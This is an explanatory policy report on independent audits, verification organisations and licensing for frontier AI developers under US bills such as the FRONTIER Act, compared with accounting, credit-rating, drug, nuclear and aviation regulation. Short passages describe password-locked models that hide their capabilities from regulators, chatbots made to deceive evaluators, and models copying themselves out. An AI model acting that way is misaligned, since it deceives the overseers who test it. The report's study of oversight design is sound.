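The signatories of the White House accord promised to work with outside auditors, who can do two different jobs. They can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework (a compliance audit) or judge whether the framework is good enough to keep risks acceptably low (an adequacy assessment).

Compliance audits alone give companies a reason to promise little. Suppose a company's framework requires two days of testing before each release to check whether the model can help with biological weapons. If the company tests for two days, it passes the audit, even if a competent biologist would have wanted two months. A rival that promised two months and stopped after seven weeks fails.

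An adequacy assessment needs a standard, and American proposals differ over who should set it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants federal minimum standards to define an adequate framework and independent outsiders to check that developers meet them. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, gave both jobs to licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares that draft to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which managers design a company's financial controls and an auditor attests that they work. The comparison holds for the controls, but a financial auditor also applies accounting rules that the company did not write.

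### One audit from start to finish

The FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed the June draft, is the most detailed American text on audits of frontier developers. Its annual audit covers only compliance. A developer's framework might, for example, require a weapons test for every new model, extra safeguards above a set score, and a safety officer's signature before anyone inside or outside the company uses the model.

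The auditor first settles which months, models and promises the audit will cover. Some promises will be too vague to check. For example, an auditor can establish whether the officer signed, but not whether the company applied "appropriate" safeguards, unless the framework defines that word.

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would give the auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a finding that is disputed later.

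The auditor has to check that each signed approval had a real test behind it. Models that nobody submitted for approval won't appear in those records, so the auditor also has to list every model that staff used from the computer logs and look for the matching signatures. It should confirm that the tested version was the one in use, and rerun some of the tests.

The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the developer "substantially complied". The auditor must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign. The bill does not define "substantially" or "material". If eleven of twelve models had a signature and staff used the twelfth for three weeks without one, some auditors would call it a paperwork error, but others would call it material if that model had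 scored highest on the weapons test.

The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is unclear about which version the government receives. One clause gives officials a redacted copy, but under another, a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section must send the Commerce Department the full version.

Follow-up is the weakest stage. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the bill sets no deadline for the company to respond. A deviation from the framework is itself a violation, for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million a day. This penalty gives the audit some force, but also gives the company a strong reason to persuade the auditor that a deviation was not material.

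### Illinois and two California bills

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way of verifying that developers follow their frameworks, and the Illinois audit fills this gap. But the audit covers only compliance, so the public has to judge whether the frameworks are good.

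Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before conducting audits that state law required. The agency would have published information about them and taken complaints of misconduct. A public register would help companies find auditors and help the state notice bad ones, though enrolment would not test an auditor's competence.

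SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, was more ambitious. In its original form, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by a certified model. Because an undeserved certificate would have offered the same legal protection as a deserved one, developers would have had good reason to choose the least demanding body. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026.

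### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, reached the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, describes it as the core of the draft without the parts on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane backed parts of the bill in September, the company's first support for federally mandated third-party assessment.

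Duties increase with a developer's size. Every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a report with each release and report incidents. A large developer must also have a framework and an annual audit. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain an IVO to assess adequacy. This last requirement applies only when a developer meets both thresholds, so one that had spent $30 billion on AI but had only $4 billion in revenue would not need an adequacy assessment.

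| | Annual audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Do the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who may do it | A third party with demonstrated competence | An organisation with a federal licence |
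| Access | Timely access, with possible limits on notes and copies | Timely access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems; the report must describe any material limits |
| Who first receives the report | The developer | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time |
| Response | No deadline | Developer replies to the IVO within 14 days; the IVO judges the reply within 7 more |

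Sending the IVO's report to both recipients at once is a good rule because it prevents the company from negotiating over a draft that officials have not seen. The IVO must also issue a supplemental report within seven days if it decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then consider an emergency order.

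An IVO applies a less reassuring standard, under which risk reduction is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $300 billion and sees a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. At a 4% chance, the expected loss is $400 billion and the model fails. Two careful verifiers could easily differ by that much on the probability of an event that has never happened. The developer would also be the main source of information about the benefits.

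Descriptions of the bill often differ from its text. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists a $500 million revenue threshold, compliance audits every six months and an expiry date after three years. Those terms come from the June draft and are not in H.R. 9925. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote that the FRONTIER Act bases obligations on what a system can do, but the bill's tiers depend on compute, revenue and spending. Even the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, differs from the text in places. It describes IVOs' access as "at any time", where the bill provides "timely access upon request", and it omits both the six-month minimum for reports and a broad immunity from lawsuits for IVOs.

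The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws survive. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring cases under the federal act.

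The bill would give developers up to a year to publish a federal framework and commission their first audit, but it would not similarly delay its preemption of state law. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027 without changes, California's framework requirement could lapse months before the federal one began, and audits under Illinois's law might never take place.

### Two plans for the next Congress

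Saxena reported that Obernolte told a September conference he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The November election gave Democrats control of the next Congress and weakened the case for a compromise on preemption. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

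That last addition would give auditors a subject the July text doesn't single out. A very large developer's IVO must already consider risks from internal use, but an annual auditor checks only what the framework covers. An audit of recursive self-improvement could examine how much of the work on the next model is done by AI systems and how much of it people review. Charnock and colleagues wanted developers to answer these questions.

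Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The sponsors were still collecting advice on the legislative text, so it was not yet settled who would choose and pay the outside reviewer.

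### A market for private regulators

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the FRONTIER Act, traces the IVO to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. In their scheme, a government decides what results it wants, such as a ceiling on a certain kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that show they can deliver them. Each AI company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators write the detailed rules and check that their clients obey, and the government checks the regulators and withdraws licences from those that fall short.

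Hadfield and Clark argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while private regulators could pay for scarce talent and would profit from inventing cheaper, better ways to control risk. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar case for licensing verifiers instead of funding a government laboratory to run the tests. It argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet, and that someone has to build the science quickly and rebuild it as models improve.

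The FRONTIER Act adopts part of Hadfield and Clark's design for private regulators. Applicants for a licence propose their own benchmarks and methods, the Commerce Department approves them, and developers choose among the licensed organisations. But these independent verification organisations are weaker than the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's design, because they can only recommend corrective action, not order it.

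Companies want cheap and painless regulation, so they may prefer a verifier that is easy to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark recognised this danger and relied on the government to hold private regulators accountable for results. This works when results are frequent. Underwriters Laboratories has certified electrical products since the 1890s for fees from manufacturers, and if it passed faulty toasters, fires and insurance claims would soon reveal it. But catastrophes from AI would be rare. If a lenient verifier's clients had a 2% chance of causing one each year, the verifier would still have a 90% chance of a clean record after five years. A strict verifier that cut the risk to 0.5% would have a 98% chance. The Foundation for American Innovation expects each verifier to build a track record, but five years of records would barely distinguish good verifiers from bad ones at preventing catastrophes,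 the outcome that matters most.

Evidence from other markets supports the worry about leniency. Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York, where drivers choose the garage that tests their car, and found that garages with more local competitors passed more cars. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as the rating agency Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave companies better ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

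The bill offers some protection by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk reduction, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to document problems. Officials can revoke a licence before a catastrophe occurs, but they need enough expertise of their own to recognise that a verifier's favourable opinion was wrong.

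### Enron and the accountants

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and approved accounts that hid billions of dollars of debt. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed the next year.

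Congress responded with Sarbanes-Oxley, which let companies keep paying their auditors but added restrictions. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor. The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must change every five years. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years, re-examining a selection of their audits.

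In 2023, PCAOB inspectors judged that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and for the four largest firms it fell from 26% to 20%. These rates don't mean that the accounts were wrong, and they probably overstate the general failure rate, because inspectors choose many audits for their higher risk. Even so, these failures occurred in a profession with detailed standards, formal qualifications and more than twenty years of public inspection, all of which frontier AI auditors would lack at the start.

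Inspection seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries that barred its inspectors. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies offer a closer parallel to adequacy assessments, because they judge how likely a future loss is. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but from the 1970s the companies issuing the bonds paid instead. Moody's switched before Standard & Poor's, which created a natural experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that between 1971 and 1974, when only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's began charging issuers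 too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

The consequences were much worse in the mortgage boom. A few investment banks put together most of the complicated mortgage securities and could take their business to whichever agency gave the best rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006. Conflicts of interest were part of the cause, but the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall everywhere at once. AI verifiers would face both problems, with even less historical data to correct optimistic risk estimates.

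Congress considered taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act directed the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would assign an agency to each complex security. The SEC studied the system but never put it in place.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from a randomised trial in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. For two years, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) and the regulator changed these rules for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other 240 kept the old rules.

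For the first group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers then returned unannounced to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, the auditors' reports clustered just below the legal limit. They showed 7% of factories exceeding the limit for airborne particles, while repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful at the factories with the new rules, so incentives explain more of the difference in honesty than the auditors' characters do. Factories under the new rules also cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations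 on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its environmental audits in 2015.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central pool. Emissions are also much easier to measure than AI safety, since two honest experts could reach opposite conclusions about the same safety framework. The result therefore applies most directly to the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether a test took place and what score the model got.

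### Payment, assignment and re-inspection in the AI laws

| | Gujarat trial | Audits of US listed companies | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random draw | Independent directors | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | Central pool | The company | The developer | The developer, by implication |
| Link between pay and findings | Flat fee, later a bonus for accuracy | Contingent fees banned | Payment may not depend on results | Left to regulations |
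| Who checks the auditor's work | Engineers, on a random sample | PCAOB | No one has a duty to | Commerce Department may order a repeat |

The American texts address outright payment for a particular result. They do much less about the subtler corruption that Gujarat exposed, where an auditor knows it will lose next year's contract if its report is unwelcome. In Illinois, too, the developer selects the auditor and may pay it. The FRONTIER Act has no rotation rule for either role. It bars the annual auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other but does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could help design a company's safety tests and later audit them.

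Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the evaluation's outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The best feature the bill shares with the Gujarat model is the power to order a repeat assessment. Officials may require one to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, after an incident or at any other time. But they are not required to use this power, and the bill does not say whether the original IVO may check its own work. Requiring random repeat assessments by a different organisation would take only a small change to the text and would make leniency much riskier for IVOs.

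Random assignment would be harder to transfer to frontier AI. A verifier might need months to learn how a frontier laboratory works, and drawing a new one every year would waste that effort and spread competing companies' secrets among more people. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, sees the continuing employment of auditors in Anthropic's draft as an improvement. A public office could preserve both expertise and independence by assigning each verifier for a fixed term of perhaps three years and paying them from a levy on all developers. The company could not dismiss a strict verifier or reward a lenient one.

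The bill also removes a pressure that accountants face, the threat of lawsuits. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, unless a victim could show by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity also covers carelessness. The bill's civil penalties for breaches of the verification rules fall on developers, so the main risk to a careless IVO would be losing its licence.

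### Who would do the work

Few organisations could do this work today. The Washington Examiner article says that the strongest independent testing comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. METR has a team of six evaluators embedded at Anthropic, and Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI. Large accounting firms have thousands of people who can test a company's controls, but not many who could tell whether a test of a model's biological-weapons capabilities was too easy. The bill requires annual auditors to follow "generally accepted" auditing methods, but hardly any exist for frontier safety frameworks.

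The Foundation for American Innovation expects the new market to attract former engineers from the AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes. The former engineers are the most likely to know a laboratory's weak points. But many will hold shares in their old employer or hope to work there again, so a strict independence rule would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

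The small number of customers is a further problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that reviewed a different federal blueprint, counted roughly five frontier laboratories. It suggested that the government could assess so few laboratories faster and more independently than private assessors, who would have to start from scratch. If five developers shared three IVOs, at least one IVO would have a single client and could not afford to lose it. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was enough to compromise the Houston office that depended on it.

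The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are. A shortage of IVOs would also delay the requirement to retain one, because a very large developer has up to a year to do so after the Commerce Department first licenses an IVO with room for a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the first licence took a year, a company could lawfully wait until January 2029 to retain an IVO.

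## Licences to train and release models

The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that check developers, but developers would not need a licence to train or release a model. Other proposals would require one.

### What a licence can attach to

A government can license AI companies, as it licenses banks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a federal charter for companies that build advanced AI. Charter holders would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Any board would take the threat of losing its charter seriously. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, so a company licence needs some check on the models as well.

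A licence for a data centre would mainly protect against theft. Belfield points to a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. The third level would probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, and the top two aim to keep out foreign states. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company met even the third level. A regulator could refuse to let a site train a very capable model until its security reached the required level.

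A licence for a training run would apply earliest. Belfield notes that governments already require permission for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments, but officials licensing a training run would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. A licence for release would let them test the finished model, but by then someone may have stolen it, and the company's staff may have used it for months. A licence for internal use would cover that period, but it would be the easiest to violate, because a company can copy a model to another of its own servers without anyone outside noticing.

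### One model, from application to review

The most detailed plan for licensing frontier models, *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), combines most of these. It adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft designs. The plan would create a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy and divide a model's life into five stages. A company could not move to the next stage until the agency agreed.

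Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It discusses the design informally with the agency and reports how much compute it expects to use. Because the figure is above 10^26, the full process applies. The agency could also require the full process for a model just below that threshold, or for one with an unusual new design.

The company then applies for permission to train. Its application describes the model and its data, the schedule, the data centres and their security, and the safety measures. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. For example, it might predict that a third of the way through, the model will correctly answer 40% to 50% of the questions on a difficult virology test. A board of officials and independent experts checks the reasoning behind the forecast, because the forecast determines how much security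 and monitoring the run needs. The company pays for unnecessary precautions if it overestimates the model's capabilities, and risks a forced pause if it underestimates them.

During the run, the company tests saved copies of the model at the agreed points. Training continues if the model scores 47%, but if it scores 70%, the company has to revise its later forecasts and perhaps tighten security. The board can then pause the run if it would not have approved the revised forecasts.

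During the months of training, the agency and the company settle what the company must show about the model before release. The agency takes the lead in drawing up the requirements, and the company plans a test for each. The agency might set requirements on bias for a model meant for the public but not for one used only by the company's own staff. If early versions can browse the web on their own, the agency can add a requirement that the model follow websites' rules for automated visitors.

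After training, the company runs the tests and submits a safety case, an argument that breaks a broad claim, such as "this model will not help a novice build a biological weapon", into smaller claims with evidence for each. The agency has full access to the model, including its weights. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, ideally without saying in advance which ones, and can add its own. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release, perhaps to vetted laboratories only.

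An approval lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal. The company must keep testing the model as new techniques appear, report incidents and near misses, and tell the agency before retraining the model to fix a fault. Inspectors visit, and the agency can fine the company or suspend or revoke the approval. The approval has no expiry date, so later review depends on these checks.

Salvador grades the difficulties as shallow, deep or "blurry", and rates secret deployment as deep. Volkswagen deceived regulators in a similar way by fitting 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have made "password-locked" models that imitate a weaker model until someone enters the password, so a company could show the regulator a harmless-looking model while using a far more capable one. A Volkswagen employee told regulators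 the truth against his supervisors' instructions, and Salvador wants strong protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Companies also have a reason not to cheat if they expect to need approval for their next model.

The pace of development is a newer problem. *Certified Safe* assumes that a developer releases a new generation of models every one to two years, but Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The US drug regulator aims to review an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. If each model took that long to review and a company kept up Anthropic's pace, seven or eight of its models would be waiting at any time. The licensing agency could review related models together, but it would then have to decide how much a model can change before it needs a new review.

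### From the 2023 proposals to the Sanders–Casar bill

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, suggested that governments might require licences to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of RAND both told the Senate that year that they supported licensing. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a law. Under it, a new oversight body would license developers on condition that they managed risks, tested models before release, governed their data properly and reported harmful incidents. The body could also audit applicants.

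The senators' bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require less. It would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, but the model would not have to pass. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent oversight, including continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports.

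Sanders's bill of March 2026 would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). This is a moratorium, since no builder could get official approval to proceed during the halt. His September bill with Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a moratorium with licensing. Development of the most advanced systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that they would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models.

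The bill would also ban some systems, which no licence could permit. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first part could cover a system that only equals people at many tasks.

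A further ban covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. By 2024, researchers had already made ordinary chatbot models deceive evaluators in experiments. Casar told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but whether it stayed available would depend on how much deception the department tolerated.

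Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and forfeit their technology. The summary sets no deadline for the department to open, so a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by not staffing it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide later reported that it was still in committee. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump, who has resisted sweeping federal oversight, could veto the bill.

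The opinion article in Common Dreams proposed requiring a federal licence for frontier developers to sell shares to the public, rather than to train models. To get one, a developer would need independent evaluation before deployment, insurance scaled to the harm it might cause, and an enforceable way to pause training that no computing contract could override. Regulators once had to approve securities issued by railways, and still approve those of electric utilities. The same duty would apply to the frontier work of companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet and Meta. Otherwise, a company could avoid the requirement by selling its shares first. A private company that never sold shares to the public would still not need a licence.

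Among the main federal proposals, only the Sanders–Casar bill and the 2023 framework would license developers.

| Proposal | Does the developer need a licence? | Does the verifier need one? | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Yes | Not specified | Never enacted |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No, but it must take part in federal testing before deployment | No | Not passed |
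| FRONTIER Act (2026) | No | Yes, for the organisations that assess very large developers | Not passed |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Yes, to operate, develop and deploy | Not in the sponsors' summary | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Not in the published outline | Undecided | Outline only |

### New drugs

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly finding the application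 incomplete, which restarted the clock. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug and to prove that the drug worked.

A company now goes to the FDA twice for a new drug. It first files a plan for testing the drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Trials usually start with a few dozen people, then move to a few hundred and then up to several thousand, and the company uses each phase to design the next. The trials can take as long as a decade. The company then applies for permission to sell the drug.

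Even so, trials miss many safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) found that 32% of 222 new medicines the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice. Only three were withdrawn, so in most cases doctors kept prescribing the drug with better information about its risks. An AI company could also add users gradually, but it couldn't return a model to the previous phase once someone had stolen a copy or the company had published the weights.

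### Nuclear reactors

Under the traditional American system, a utility needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. Since 1989 utilities have been able to apply for both together, but they must still show that the finished plant meets the approved criteria before loading fuel. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) find the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a useful model because it requires features that prevent accidents. For AI, they suggest isolating systems from outside networks and preventing models from copying themselves to outside systems.

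Separate permits can be very expensive for the company. The Long Island Lighting Company received its construction permit for the Shoreham plant in 1973 and eventually spent about $6 billion on it. Local officials then refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never operated commercially. An AI developer with a permit to train would also risk refusal at the release stage, but it would find out much sooner and might still win approval for a narrower use.

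Licensing did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a reactor partly melted down three months after entering commercial service. But the plant's containment building, which the regulator required, kept most of the radioactive material inside. No radiation release from an American commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public. Regulation was also one reason utilities ordered very few reactors after the 1970s, along with high interest rates, poor construction management and cheap gas.

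### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

The FAA approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the factory that will make copies of it. Many of its rules are specific. Emergency lights, for example, must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The agency adds special conditions for novel features, and the Airbus A380 needed 32 of them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration can't do all its certification work alone, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers to make findings on its behalf. By late 2016, when Boeing was losing sales to Airbus, Boeing's own staff were handling most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX. According to a later House committee investigation, 39% of respondents to a company survey that year reported possible undue pressure.

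The MAX included software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. Boeing had assumed pilots would correct a false activation within seconds, so it did not class the failure as catastrophic, a classification that would have required more protection. Boeing then made the software more powerful during testing, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Sensor readings went wrong on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

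A new AI agency would also be short of experts and tempted to rely on the developer's. Developers would constantly ask it to treat a new model as a small change to an approved one. The MAX was legally a revision of a design from the 1960s, and *Certified Safe* recounts that in 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the plane from a requirement on crew alerts. After the crashes, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and limited what the FAA could delegate before checking the assumptions behind a new design. An AI law could include similar rules from the start. It could let company staff run routine tests but reserve judgements about new capabilities for the agency, and require another review whenever a reviewed model became more powerful.

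The aviation system still has an impressive record. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the victims of the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad. A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but the cause was not a design approval.

### What these regulators have that AI lacks

| | FDA | NRC | FAA |
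|---|---|---|---|
| Permission required for | Human trials, then sale | Construction, then operation | Each design, then production |
| Main evidence | Controlled trials on patients | Analysis of possible accidents; inspection of the plant | Ground and flight tests |
| Acceptable risk | Benefits outweigh risks for the intended patients | Nearby residents' risk of sudden death rises by no more than 0.1% of their risk from other accidents | A catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours |
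| What AI lacks | A test group whose results predict wider use | Long records of how components fail | Stable designs and detailed test rules |

There is no agreed level of acceptable risk for frontier AI, and tests could not easily show that a model met one. Suppose a regulator accepts at most one harmful answer per million requests. If a model gives no harmful answers in *n* randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the developer would need about three million tests without a harmful answer. Automated testing could do this, but attackers don't choose requests at random; they search for one that works and then share it.

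A safety case can break the risk into parts, and *Certified Safe* describes a proposal to give each claim a probability and combine them. If a case depends on 20 independent claims all being true, and each is 99.7% likely, the chance that all 20 hold is 0.997^20, or about 94%. With 200 claims it falls to about 55%. A false claim would not necessarily lead to a disaster, especially if the company had backup safeguards. But someone still has to estimate the probabilities, and there is little experience of AI catastrophes to base them on.

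Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) consider this a basic mismatch, because approval regulation works with large samples and well-defined risks. They also warn that regulators may prepare for nothing worse than what has already happened. Salvador, who favours licensing, accepts much of this and says that the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements is among the deepest problems. *Certified Safe* suggests starting with broad principles and reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, then writing specific rules as experience grows.

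Drug regulation shows that a licensing system can begin before its tests are mature. The FDA gained its power over new drugs in 1938, and many of today's clinical trial methods developed later, partly because companies needed evidence the agency would accept. AI licensing could likewise create demand for better tests. The FDA, though, started from a clear case of harm, a drug that had poisoned people. Until better AI tests exist, an agency with vague standards could approve or refuse nearly every model, and either choice would be hard to challenge.

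### Competition, capture and delay

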